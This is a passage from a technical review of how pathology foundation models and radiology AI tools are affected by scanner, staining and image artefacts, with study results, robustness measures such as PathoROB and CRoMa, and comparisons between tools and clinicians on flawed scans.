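If the scans agreed 90% of the time and 50% agreement were expected by chance, κ would be 0.8. The actual values ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCH v1.5 on ER. Even κ needs careful interpretation, because only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive, and a network that classifies nearly everyone as negative will give mostly the same results across scans.

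The predicted probabilities also shifted between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another. For most pairs of scanners, the smoothed curve deviated systematically from the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. If the average probability for the same patients differs between two scanners, at least one of the averages must differ from the true frequency of disease, so the model is miscalibrated on at least one scanner.

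Random disagreement between scanners can also move such a curve off the diagonal, because a slide with an extreme score on one scanner tends to get a less extreme score on the next. The curves for the two Hamamatsu scanners stayed close to the diagonal, so rescanning adds little of this noise. Some of the deviation between scanners of different makes may still be random.

### Why the AUC can stay the same

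Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the feature vectors that the foundation model H-Optimus-0 produced for the same tissue on different scanners. The cloud of points had a similar shape for each scanner, which suggests that a scanner mainly adds an almost constant offset to every vector. Such an offset may help explain how scores can change without affecting the AUC.

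The effect of a constant offset is easy to calculate. Suppose the final layer computes a score from a slide vector h using learned weights w and a constant b. If a new scanner adds the same vector d to every patch, then

new score = w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

The attention weights sum to one, so d passes through the averaging unchanged if those weights stay the same. The extra term w·d is then identical for every slide, so the AUC doesn't change, as with the invented scanner that added 0.3 to every score. Real scanners alter the attention weights and shift some tissue more than others, so the AUC can change somewhat too.

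If the training slides never included the new scanner, nothing in training specifically pushes w to cancel d. This may be why larger and newer foundation models did not reliably do better in the Stockholm study. The two most consistent models, CONCH and CONCH v1.5, had also learned from images paired with text, but they were not among the best at predicting grade or protein status.

Two other studies of rescanned or restained tissue reached somewhat different conclusions. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned lung cancer specimens on several machines and again found that the scanner affected foundation models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports "encouraging robustness" for UNI 2, Virchow and TITAN on soft tissue tumours. The models did especially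 well when the training set included a few slides with varied stains, so part of that robustness came from task-specific training.

### A protocol for testing stain

Restaining hundreds of slides would be slow and expensive. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, measured real stains and then recoloured existing slides to match them. They tested models that predict whether a bowel cancer has microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that helps doctors choose treatment.

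The method starts by converting brightness to optical density:

OD = −log(I ÷ I₀)

I is the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, and I₀ is the brightness without any tissue, usually 255. Optical density is convenient because it adds across layers of stain. If one layer lets half the light through, two such layers let a quarter through and have twice the optical density.

The software then splits each pixel into the two stains and a remainder:

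OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

Each s is a stain's colour, written as three numbers for red, green and blue, and each i is the amount of that stain in the pixel. H stands for haematoxylin, E for eosin and R for any remaining colour that is not due to either stain. To imitate another laboratory's slides, the software changes the amounts or the colours and converts the result back into an image, without changing the shapes of the cells.

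In the first of the protocol's three steps, the researchers measured 77 combinations of stain and scanner in PLISM and chose four as targets. Two had the weakest and strongest staining. The other two had the most similar and most distinct stain colours, with angles between s_H and s_E of 5.0° and 15.9° respectively. Nuclei stand out less from the surrounding tissue when the colours are similar.

The second step was to measure the test slides, which came from 738 patients in the SurGen collection. Their colour angles ranged from 5.1° to 23.6°, and their stain strengths covered nearly the whole range between the weak and strong targets. The four targets were therefore realistic, although a laboratory would rarely produce an entire collection at one extreme.

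Finally, the researchers ran 306 models on the original slides and all four recoloured versions. They had trained 300 themselves on TCGA slides, 100 each with feature vectors from UNI 2, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2. Across these 300, they varied the random starting point, the split of the data and the hospitals included, to imitate the variety of models a hospital might receive. The other six were publicly available.

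The researchers defined robustness as the gap between a model's highest and lowest AUC over the five versions, so a smaller gap means a more robust model. A model with AUCs of 0.90, 0.89, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 would have a gap of 0.04.

AUCs on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and gaps from 0.007 to 0.079. The correlation between the two was −0.28 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.17). Since a smaller gap is better, this means the more accurate models tended to be slightly more robust. The paper calls this a weak inverse correlation between performance and robustness, which is easy to misread as the opposite. The correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the gap, so a high AUC on the original slides is a poor guide to how a model will handle another stain. The correlation was stronger among the UNI 2 models, at −0.51, and the H-Optimus-1 models showed no clear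 correlation.

Most models changed little, but some lost a lot:

| Stain | Median change in AUC | Largest fall | Models that did best with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 65 |
| Weak | −0.005 | −0.045 | 30 |
| Strong | +0.001 | −0.044 | 127 |
| Distinct colours | −0.001 | −0.032 | 51 |
| Similar colours | −0.006 | −0.078 | 33 |

Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Their AUCs were too close to tell apart with 738 patients, but their gaps differed more clearly: 0.009 to 0.013 for the UNI 2 models and 0.020 to 0.024 for the H-Optimus-1 models. A hospital could compare gaps to choose between models that look equally accurate, but it would need to confirm the choice on other patients, because the researchers picked these ten for having small gaps on this set.

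The protocol changes only colour and stain strength. Because it relies on the AUC, it would also miss a uniform shift in scores, which can occur between scanners. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

The effects of staining and scanning are difficult to separate. In PLISM, the angle between the two colours varied more with the staining protocol than with the scanner, but stain strength varied slightly more with the scanner. A slide may therefore look weakly stained on screen partly because of the scanner.

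### What the feature vectors reveal about the hospital

Stain, scanner and preparation can together leave a centre signature, which is information that reveals which hospital or scanner produced an image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) tested how strongly ten pathology foundation models encode this signature. The tests used 2,000 TCGA patches from five centres, covering breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancers.

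A simple classifier could identify the centre where a patch was prepared from Phikon-v2's feature vectors with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for always guessing the most common centre. It identified the cancer type with 83.0% accuracy. With UNI, the figures were 95.6% for the centre and 71.3% for the cancer type. Each cancer type came from a different organ, so the classifier identified the centre more accurately than the organ, such as breast or liver.

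A centre signature can reflect differences between hospitals' patients as well as artefacts. Individual slides have signatures too. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), a simple classifier identified which of nine prostate slides from one hospital a patch came from with 81 to 90% accuracy, depending on the foundation model, compared with 11% by chance. Some of that signature must come from the stain and some from the patient's tissue, but this design cannot separate the two. The Stockholm study is better evidence that foundation models encode the scanner itself.

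Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the comparison to 20 foundation models, 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes. Their benchmark, PathoROB, contains four datasets and tests both the models' feature vectors and the results of other programs that use them. All the models showed centre effects, though some were much less affected than others.

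### Counting neighbours

The main measure in both studies is the robustness index, which compares the pull of biology with the pull of the hospital. For every patch, software finds the k patches with the most similar feature vectors, its nearest neighbours. De Jong and colleagues used k = 50 and defined the index as a ratio:

R = neighbours of the same biological class ÷ neighbours from the same centre

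Both counts are totals over all patches in the dataset. A value above 1 means patches share their biology with their neighbours more often than they share a hospital with them. The value has no upper limit in principle.

PathoROB leaves out neighbours that match on both counts, because they give no indication of whether biology or the hospital brought them close. It also leaves out those that match on neither:

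RI = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre. This version runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that class and centre have equal influence.

Here are three invented sets of ten neighbours for a tumour patch from hospital A:

| Neighbours | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
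| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Tumour, another hospital (SO) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, hospital A (OS) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Healthy, another hospital | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 ratio | 9 ÷ 7 = 1.29 | 7 ÷ 7 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| PathoROB index | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0.00 |

In the third set, the ratio is 0.80, which might look like a fairly good score, while PathoROB's index is zero. Because the same neighbours give such different values, scores from the two versions can't be meaningfully compared.

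On the original ratio, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88 and Virchow2 1.2. Virchow2 was the only model above 1. On PathoROB's index, the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to Ebbert and Della Corte. These are averages over several datasets, and the differences between datasets can be large. Li and colleagues list the following values:

| Model | Camelyon (breast cancer spread) | TCGA (several organs) | Tolkach ESCA (oesophagus) |
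|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UNI | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

UNI appears to do reasonably well on two of the datasets. But on Camelyon, where the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue, most of an image's informative neighbours in UNI's representation come from the same hospital but have a different diagnosis.

Virchow2 has a high index, but it was among the weakest models in the Stockholm study of rescanned slides, and Schoenpflug and colleagues found it less stable than UNI 2 when the stain changed. These results are compatible because the index is relative. A scanner can shift Virchow2's vectors a long way, and the index will stay high if the difference between tumour and normal tissue shifts them further. Matching one breast cancer slide among 384 depends on much finer differences, which the scanner can more easily obscure.

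### Does a centre signature harm the diagnosis?

A model could encode the hospital perfectly in its feature vectors and still diagnose well, provided that the classifier on top does not use that information. Feature vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a classifier does not have to use all of them, so a strong hospital signature does not prove that diagnosis is harmed.

Some results support this objection. Among the seven models that Ebbert and Della Corte tested, HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signature, with 90.3% of patches traced to the right slide. It was also the most accurate at grading prostate tissue on slides it had not seen, at 59.7%. Virchow2 had one of the weakest signatures, and its accuracy was 47.2%. But HistoEncoder was trained specifically on prostate tissue, which could explain both its better grading and stronger slide signature. The test also used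 nine slides from one hospital, so it cannot show how either model would perform at another.

A small network trained on varied slides may also learn to ignore the signature. One of the public models in the staining study was among the best three for both accuracy and steadiness, even though it used feature vectors from CTransPath, an older model that Schoenpflug and colleagues describe as less robust. The public model's developers had trained its small network, which takes those vectors as input, with slides from more than 13,000 patients in 16 patient groups.

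De Jong and colleagues found evidence on the other side when they traced classification errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the wrong votes would have come from the patch's own centre.

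The share was higher than that for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the same centre as the patch being classified. A breast cancer patch could therefore be labelled colon cancer because it resembled colon slides from the same laboratory.

This result shows that a centre signature can cause errors, but voting among neighbours is especially prone to them because it compares whole feature vectors and has no weights to ignore part of them. Software that searches an archive for similar cases or sorts images into groups works the same way.

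A classifier can ignore an institution's staining and scanner signature, but it can also use it as a shortcut, as the pneumonia classifier did when it identified hospitals. This is easy with some public data, such as TCGA, where each source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so identifying the source also identifies the cancer.

In the journal version of the PathoROB study, published in June 2026, Kömen and colleagues tested trained classifiers, search and grouping. They report that models with a low robustness index generalised less well and could cause serious diagnostic errors in all three uses. Correcting the stain or the feature vectors reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

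In the skin tumour study, Meseguer and colleagues found that models with weaker centre signatures tended to diagnose better. The signature explained 43% of the variation in accuracy between models when slides were classified by their similarity to an average example of each tumour type, and 35% when a trained attention network classified them. The lower figure for the trained network fits the idea that training helps a classifier ignore which hospital a slide came from. Both relations could be due to chance, because the study compared only eight foundation models.

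A centre signature is thus a risk factor for misdiagnosis. The risk is greatest when software compares feature vectors directly or when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. Even without that correlation, a new scanner can shift a trained classifier's scores, as happened with the Stockholm slides. The number of patients who would be misdiagnosed cannot be determined from a test of the feature vectors alone.

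### A margin for every patch and slide

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (July 2026) pointed out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that PathoROB's index often ignores most of the data. On Camelyon, the index uses the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch. These usually share both the patch's class and its hospital, so they count towards neither SO (same class, other hospital) nor OS (other class, same hospital). Depending on the foundation model, only 10 to 46% of patches contributed to the index. UNI's low value on this dataset was based on fewer than one patch in ten.

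High accuracy on Camelyon can mislead. A vote among the labelled patches with the most similar Hibou-L vectors separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, even though the hospital influenced Hibou-L's vectors more than those of any other model tested. Most of the votes came from the patch's own hospital, and a new hospital would have no labelled patches to supply them.

Grisi and colleagues propose the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa). For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital, however far away they are. It then compares the two groups' average distances to give a margin between −1 and 1. The margin is positive if the first group is closer on average, which means biology has the stronger influence, and negative if the second group is closer.

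Every patch gets its own margin, so developers can see the spread as well as the average. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median margin on Camelyon, 0.20, but 13% of patches had a margin of zero or below with Virchow2, compared with 23% with CONCH. The average margin of the worst tenth of patches was also lower with CONCH. With Hibou-L, 99% of patches had a margin of zero or below. The worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for all 20 models on all three datasets.

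The new measure, the margin, adds little for ranking models. Its ranking on Camelyon correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from PathoROB's index, and measuring how easily a classifier could identify the hospital gave almost the same order. The margin is also somewhat relevant to the dispute over harm, because when Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' vectors, models with higher margins lost less accuracy to shortcut learning. Unlike a vote among neighbours, such classifiers can ignore parts of a vector.

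The study also examines whole slides. Some newer foundation models produce one feature vector for an entire slide, so the hospital doesn't have to train a network to combine the patches. Averaging over thousands of patches should cancel random differences between them, but it doesn't remove the effect of a stain or scanner, which is similar across all the patches.

Grisi and colleagues built a set of prostate biopsies called PCaBiop to test four of these slide models, and found patterns similar to those for patches. Some slides still lay closer to slides with a different diagnosis from the same hospital than to slides with the same diagnosis from elsewhere. Developers can use a margin calculated for each slide to check whether such cases are concentrated in one hospital or one type of cancer. Pathologists cannot use it to identify such a case in a new patient, because calculating it requires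 knowing the diagnosis.

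## Audits and reader comparisons on flawed clinical images

If a system does badly on a flawed image, a pathologist or radiologist might have done no better, so the fault is not necessarily in the software. A fair test gives the system and the specialists the same flawed images from real patients, but few researchers have run one. More often, specialists audit a tool's past results, picking out the errors and recording a likely cause for each.

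### How often clinical scans have artefacts

Estimates of how often motion artefacts occur depend heavily on who checks the scans. For *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, Krag, Müller and colleagues divided 775 brain scans among five radiology residents, with two independently checking each scan for signs of movement. Both residents saw movement in 57 scans (7.4%), and at least one did in 191 (24.6%). The five residents' individual rates ranged from 11 to 25%. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was only 0.36, even though they had a guide with example images.

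Krag and colleagues cite an earlier study of 192 MRI examinations that found movement artefacts in 8% of outpatients but 29% of inpatients and emergency patients.

Metal often causes artefacts in CT scans. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, examined 527 consecutive head scans from a Sydney hospital and found metal artefacts in 111 (21%), mostly from dental fillings, earrings and ear implants. Only 18 of these were severe. Four other scans had severe flaws from movement or faulty acquisition. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, found artefacts in 7.1% of 1,419 head CT scans from a Bulgarian hospital, after excluding images too poor to read.

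Radiologists also disagree about whether a flawed scan is still usable. In *Real-world Inter-rater Agreement of PI-QUAL Version 2*, four radiologists judged whether the quality of 352 prostate MRI scans was adequate, and they agreed only 53% of the time. One of them applied the technical criteria strictly and rejected 83% of the scans.

Poor images reduce experts' accuracy as well. The review *Prostate imaging scoring systems* describes a study of 246 patients in which the AUC for significant prostate cancer was 0.79 on the best MRI scans and 0.66 on the others. Radiologists also called 27% of scans at the lowest quality grade indeterminate, compared with 8% at the highest. The treating doctor at least learns of the uncertainty from an indeterminate result, but a tool that answers only yes or no cannot report it.

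### Stroke patients who moved during MRI

The most direct comparison comes from the 775 scans that Krag and colleagues checked for movement. The patients had gone to a Danish hospital with a suspected stroke in 2020. The researchers compared the original radiology reports with results from Apollo, a commercial tool that flags haemorrhage (bleeding), ischaemia (damage from a blocked blood supply) and tumours on scans. A neuroradiologist decided the correct diagnosis in each case.

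| Accuracy for | Tool, no movement | Tool, movement | Reports, no movement | Reports, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 88.2% | 66.7% | 99.7% | 93.0% |
| Ischaemia | 88.6% | 84.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Tumour | 87.3% | 84.2% | 98.2% | 100% |

Only the two falls for haemorrhage were statistically significant. The tool's fall came almost entirely from false alarms. Among patients without a haemorrhage, it raised a false alarm on 85 of 709 scans without movement (12%) and on 18 of 54 scans with movement (33%). The radiology reports for the same patients contained no false alarms on scans without movement and two on scans with movement.

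The radiologists therefore raised far fewer false alarms on the same flawed images. But accuracy is a poor summary because only 12 of the 775 patients had a haemorrhage. Answering "no haemorrhage" for all 57 patients who moved would have been right 94.7% of the time, more often than the radiologists' reports were. The tool detected 11 of the 12 haemorrhages, and the radiologists reported 8. Three of the 12 patients had moved, and the tool detected two of their haemorrhages while the radiologists reported one. These numbers are too small to show which was better at finding haemorrhages on flawed scans.

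The size of the radiologists' advantage also depends on the measure. Their errors on haemorrhage rose from 2 in 718 scans to 4 in 57, about a 25-fold increase in rate, while the tool's rose from 85 in 718 to 19 in 57, less than threefold. A ratio based on two errors is very uncertain, but the radiologists did start from a much lower error rate, and movement affected them too.

Haemorrhage detection may have suffered most because the MRI sequences most sensitive to blood take a long time to record. Of these sequences, 11% had movement artefacts, compared with 4 to 6% of the other two types.

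Krag and colleagues also calculated how many of the tool's errors movement could explain:

share explained = (error rate in all patients − error rate without movement) ÷ error rate in all patients

For haemorrhage, the extra errors on scans of patients who moved made up about 12% of the tool's errors, calculated as (13.4% − 11.8%) ÷ 13.4%. The tool made 19 of its 104 errors on those scans, and would have made about 7 there if the error rate had matched that of other patients. Most of its errors occurred on scans without visible movement. The 12% share rises to 21% if one resident's judgement is enough to count a scan as flawed. For ischaemia and tumours, the share was only 3% and 2% respectively.

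Other artefacts may explain more of the errors. Diffusion-weighted MRI, the main sequence for finding a fresh stroke, is distorted where brain meets air or bone. The residents did not count this distortion because it is normal for that sequence. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, researchers attributed 128 of another tool's 321 false-positive lesions (40%) to such distortions. An earlier analysis of mostly the same Danish patients, *Diagnostic test accuracy study of a commercially available deep learning algorithm* (2023), also found more false alarms for ischaemia when the diffusion-weighted images had artefacts.

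Movement may not have caused all the extra false alarms, because the patients who moved were older than the others (78 on average, compared with 67) and more often had weakness or paralysis in a limb (46%, compared with 21%). Apollo is approved for patients aged 15 to 75, but the researchers set no upper age limit. They also did not adjust for age when they compared accuracy, so some of the false alarms may be due to the patients' older brains.

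The comparison also favoured the radiologists. They worked under normal clinical conditions, with a referral describing the patient's symptoms, while the tool had only the images. The neuroradiologist who decided the correct diagnosis could read the radiologists' reports, which may have made agreement with them more likely.

Repeat images may also have helped the radiologists. Staff had recorded at least one sequence again in 96 patients. A radiologist can ignore the spoiled version and read the better one. Apollo analyses both and labels the whole scan positive if it detects something in either, so a false alarm on the spoiled version remains even if the repeat is clean. Any effect was small, since Apollo's accuracy for haemorrhage was 82% in patients with repeats and 87% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

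### False alarms from CT haemorrhage tools

Fresh blood is brighter than brain tissue on a CT scan, so a bright streak from bone, metal or movement can look like a haemorrhage. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined the results of a tool called qER at a British company that reads scans remotely for hospitals. The auditors blamed movement for 21 of the tool's 69 false alarms, more than any other cause.

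Three hospital studies also recorded causes. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) tested another version of qER on patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested Aidoc software in Geneva. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested RAPID ICH in Denmark.

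| Study | Scans | False alarms | Attributed to artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettet and colleagues | 1,315 | 69 | 21 (30%), movement |
| Mabit and colleagues | 682 | 46 | 9 (20%), beam hardening |
| Pedrini and colleagues | 2,153 | 101 | 16 (16%), all artefacts |
| Antulov and colleagues | 844 | 203 | 14 (7%), streaks or beam hardening |

Most of the other false alarms came from real features of the head that are also bright on CT, such as calcium deposits, tumours, veins and thickened membranes. The percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different categories. The Danish figure is also low partly because the tool raised many other false alarms. The Danish study used version 1.0 of RAPID ICH. Version 3.0 has since replaced it, and other researchers have reported far fewer false alarms with the newer version.

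As with the stroke MRI scans, artefacts were mainly associated with false alarms. The British auditors attributed none of qER's 16 missed haemorrhages to movement, and they praised the tool for finding a haemorrhage inside a surgical cavity on a scan with movement artefacts. But if an artefact completely hid a haemorrhage, the auditor would probably have missed it too, and the audit would have counted the tool's answer as correct.

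Three of the studies compared the tool with doctors in training:

| Study | Tool: sensitivity | Tool: specificity | Doctors: sensitivity | Doctors: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrini and colleagues, residents on duty | 84.0% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Antulov and colleagues, one first-year resident | 87.3% | 74.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Mabit and colleagues, residents on night shifts | 90.5% | 95.8% | 85.7% | 99.3% |

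The doctors raised fewer false alarms in all three studies. On the French night shifts they also missed 3 of 21 haemorrhages, two of which the tool found. None of the studies gives separate results for the doctors on flawed scans. In Geneva, however, the residents raised only about eight false alarms in total, so artefacts caused at most about half as many false alarms for them as for the tool. The residents had one advantage, because the reference diagnosis came from a senior radiologist who had checked their preliminary report.

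### Comparing errors with correct results

A list of causes cannot show whether artefacts make errors more likely. If movement is visible on 30% of false alarms, this means little unless one knows how often it is visible on scans that the tool read correctly. The British tool correctly cleared 1,134 scans, and the number of these with movement could change the conclusion completely:

| Assumed share of cleared scans with movement | False-alarm rate with movement | False-alarm rate without movement |
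|---|---|---|
| 7% | 21% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 5.7% |

Movement would make a false alarm almost five times as likely in the first case and would make no difference in the second. Both assumed rates are close to those Krag and colleagues report or cite for MRI, though movement is probably less common on CT.

Pettet and colleagues also had only one auditor examine each scan, and that auditor could see the tool's answer and the original report. The manufacturer warns users that movement can cause errors, so an auditor may have been quick to choose movement as the explanation. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer and others for the company that uses the tool.

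Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, tested a Siemens haemorrhage-detection tool on 432 head CT scans from a German emergency department. Artefacts were almost as common among its 51 correct detections as among its 39 false alarms. Movement artefacts were present in 16% of the correct detections and 18% of the false alarms, and pronounced beam hardening in 8% and 10%. Removing all the scans with these artefacts raised the share of alarms that were correct only from 56.7% to 58.2%.

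This is evidence that artefacts did not cause most of the tool's false alarms, but the correct detections were not an ideal comparison group. Patients with a haemorrhage may be confused or restless and therefore move more. Movement would then be common among the correct detections regardless of how it affects the tool, which could hide a real effect on false alarms. Scans without a haemorrhage that the tool correctly cleared would have been a better comparison.

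Wang and colleagues tested VeriScout, a tool whose developers had removed scans with severe artefacts from its training data. It still did about as well on scans with metal artefacts (specificity 0.98, sensitivity 0.91) as on the whole set (specificity 0.96, sensitivity 0.92). Some of the researchers belong to the organisation that makes the platform VeriScout runs on.

Most of the metal artefacts were mild or moderate, however, and they lay mainly near the teeth and ears. The published figures imply that the tool raised no false alarms on the 72 haemorrhage-free scans with mild or moderate metal artefacts, and two on the 17 with severe ones. The false-alarm rate with severe artefacts was therefore about 12%, compared with 3.6% for all haemorrhage-free scans. This gap could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the claim that severe artefacts made no difference. The study included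 only four severe cases of movement or faulty acquisition, so it provides almost no evidence about those flaws.

In the Bulgarian study, Halil and colleagues decided before the analysis to compare scans with and without artefacts. BrainScan raised one false alarm for ischaemia in each group, giving a specificity of 98.8% with artefacts and 99.9% without. Sensitivity was slightly higher with artefacts, at 64.7% compared with 58.7%, but only 17 patients with ischaemia had flawed scans, which the researchers warn is too few to rule out an effect.

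BrainScan's high threshold may also have limited false alarms from artefacts. The manufacturer had set it so high that the tool missed 41% of ischaemic strokes, and an artefact would have to look very much like a stroke to exceed it. Halil and colleagues calculated that a much lower threshold would raise sensitivity to 86.1% with no loss of specificity. But they had no scores for the scans that the tool had correctly cleared, so they gave them all a score of zero, which meant that no threshold above zero could turn any of them into a false alarm. In practice, a lower threshold might produce more false alarms, including some from artefacts.

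### Scans missing from the results

Researchers often remove the worst images before measuring a system's performance. Antulov and colleagues excluded 36 of 880 CT scans because they had severe artefacts or were incomplete. Even if the tool had raised a false alarm on all 36, its overall specificity would have fallen only from 74.0% to 70.7%. The exclusion therefore has little effect on overall specificity, but it removes the scans that would show how the tool handles severe flaws.

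Technical failures can remove flawed scans less visibly. The British audit covered only scans that the tool had analysed successfully. Mabit and colleagues left out 67 scans for which they could find no result from the tool, and poor images may have caused some of these failures. Krag and colleagues excluded 25 of 800 patients because important sequences were missing, no sequence was good enough for a diagnosis, or the tool could not process the scan.

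Excluding flawed scans can also change the mix of patients. In the Danish stroke study, 11% of patients with ischaemia had movement artefacts, compared with 6% of patients without ischaemia. Removing scans with movement artefacts would therefore have removed a larger share of the patients with ischaemia.

Even a complete set of scans would leave the cause of each error uncertain. A false alarm may lie on a streak close to a calcium deposit, and an auditor has to judge by eye which of the two misled the tool. A scan of the same patient without the streak could show which one did, but doctors rarely have reason to repeat a CT scan they can read.

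### Radiologists and networks on filtered mammograms

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding the flaw themselves. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred most of the images in 720 breast X-ray examinations with a Gaussian filter. They asked ten radiologists to look for cancer in the examinations, then gave the same examinations to neural networks. With a cutoff of 1 millimetre, the filter kept 88% of the contrast in a pattern that repeated every 2 millimetres, 61% in one that repeated every millimetre, and 14% in one that repeated every half-millimetre.

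There were nine strengths, including no filter. Each radiologist saw an examination only once, at a randomly chosen strength, because remembering a clearer version would have spoiled the test. The networks processed every examination at all nine strengths. To fill the gaps in the radiologists' results, the researchers used a statistical model:

probability of answering "cancer" = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

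Here σ converts any number into a probability. The other terms stand for the type of lesion (b), the individual case (μ), the strength of the filter (γ) and the habits of the reader (ν). A filter effect of −1 lowers the probability from 50% to 27% when the remaining terms add up to zero. The model separates the effect of blur from the difficulty of the case and the caution of the reader.

The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, and blur made both radiologists and networks worse at recognising the cancerous ones. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger. Blur clearly reduced the networks' ability to tell cancerous ones from healthy tissue but had almost no effect on the radiologists'. When Makino and colleagues combined the two types, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur.

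The researchers then trained new networks on blurred images. For soft tissue lesions, blur no longer reduced the networks' ability to separate cancer from healthy tissue. The blurred images still contained the information needed for a diagnosis, and the original networks had failed because such images were unfamiliar. For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, which suggests that blur had removed information the networks needed. Even so, blur impaired the new networks less than the radiologists on these lesions, though the radiologists had no comparable chance to practise on blurred images.

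A further test located the fine detail that the original networks relied on. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious areas on each image from 120 examinations. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside these areas reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks had apparently learned to use fine texture across the breast, which the radiologists did not need.

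This is the clearest evidence that experts can read an image correctly despite a flaw that misleads a network, but its scope is narrow. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, and about 30 of these had soft tissue lesions. The blur was also simulated with a filter that acted equally in all directions, whereas a patient's movement blurs a mammogram mainly in one direction.

### Few comparisons in pathology

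Few studies give pathologists and software the same blurred or badly stained slides. Most of the evidence comes from short error reviews within studies designed to measure something else.

The most informative of these studies concerns Mohs surgery, in which a surgeon removes a skin cancer layer by layer and checks each layer under a microscope. In *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, specialists re-examined slides that a model had misclassified. On slides from Helsinki, some missed tumours lay in scars or tissue folds, but many were so small that the experts had trouble finding them too. Several false alarms occurred on slides with folds, blur or sections cut at an angle.

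On slides from the Radboud centre in the Netherlands, the model missed 22 tumours. Six were very small, but the experts could clearly see the other 16. The researchers suggest that a different scanner, different cutting methods and the age of the slides may explain the misses, though the slides were generally well preserved. The experts had an easier task than the model because they were reviewing known misses and knew each slide contained a tumour.

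*An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* reports that the tumours the algorithm missed had no obvious tissue pattern in common. The only noticeable factor was that some of the samples were poorly cut, poorly stained or mechanically damaged. The misses didn't change any patient's overall result, because other samples from the same patient also contained cancer. The algorithm also found tumours that pathologists had originally missed.

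Burns from surgery seem to cause false alarms. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* applied an algorithm trained on needle biopsies to prostate tissue that surgeons had removed with an electric loop or a laser. False alarms were more common in burnt, torn or distorted tissue, but crowded benign glands and inflammation also caused them. Another prostate study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, describes its model as robust to differences in stain but calls artefacts that hide tissue a significant remaining challenge.

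*Automated Classification of Lymphoma Subtypes From Histopathological Images* reports that a network was more accurate than experienced pathologists, particularly on images with "rich details or blurred edges". This is weak evidence about artefacts, because the phrase could describe tissue with indistinct boundaries rather than a slide that is out of focus.

Routine use of a tool may not reveal the errors that flawed images cause. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a tool that checks breast biopsies after a pathologist has read them. Its alerts usefully led pathologists to revise some diagnoses, but counting revisions reveals only the errors that the tool caught. If a blurred area hides a cancer from both the pathologist and the tool, the tool raises no alert and the error is not counted.

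## Mammography systems after a change of equipment

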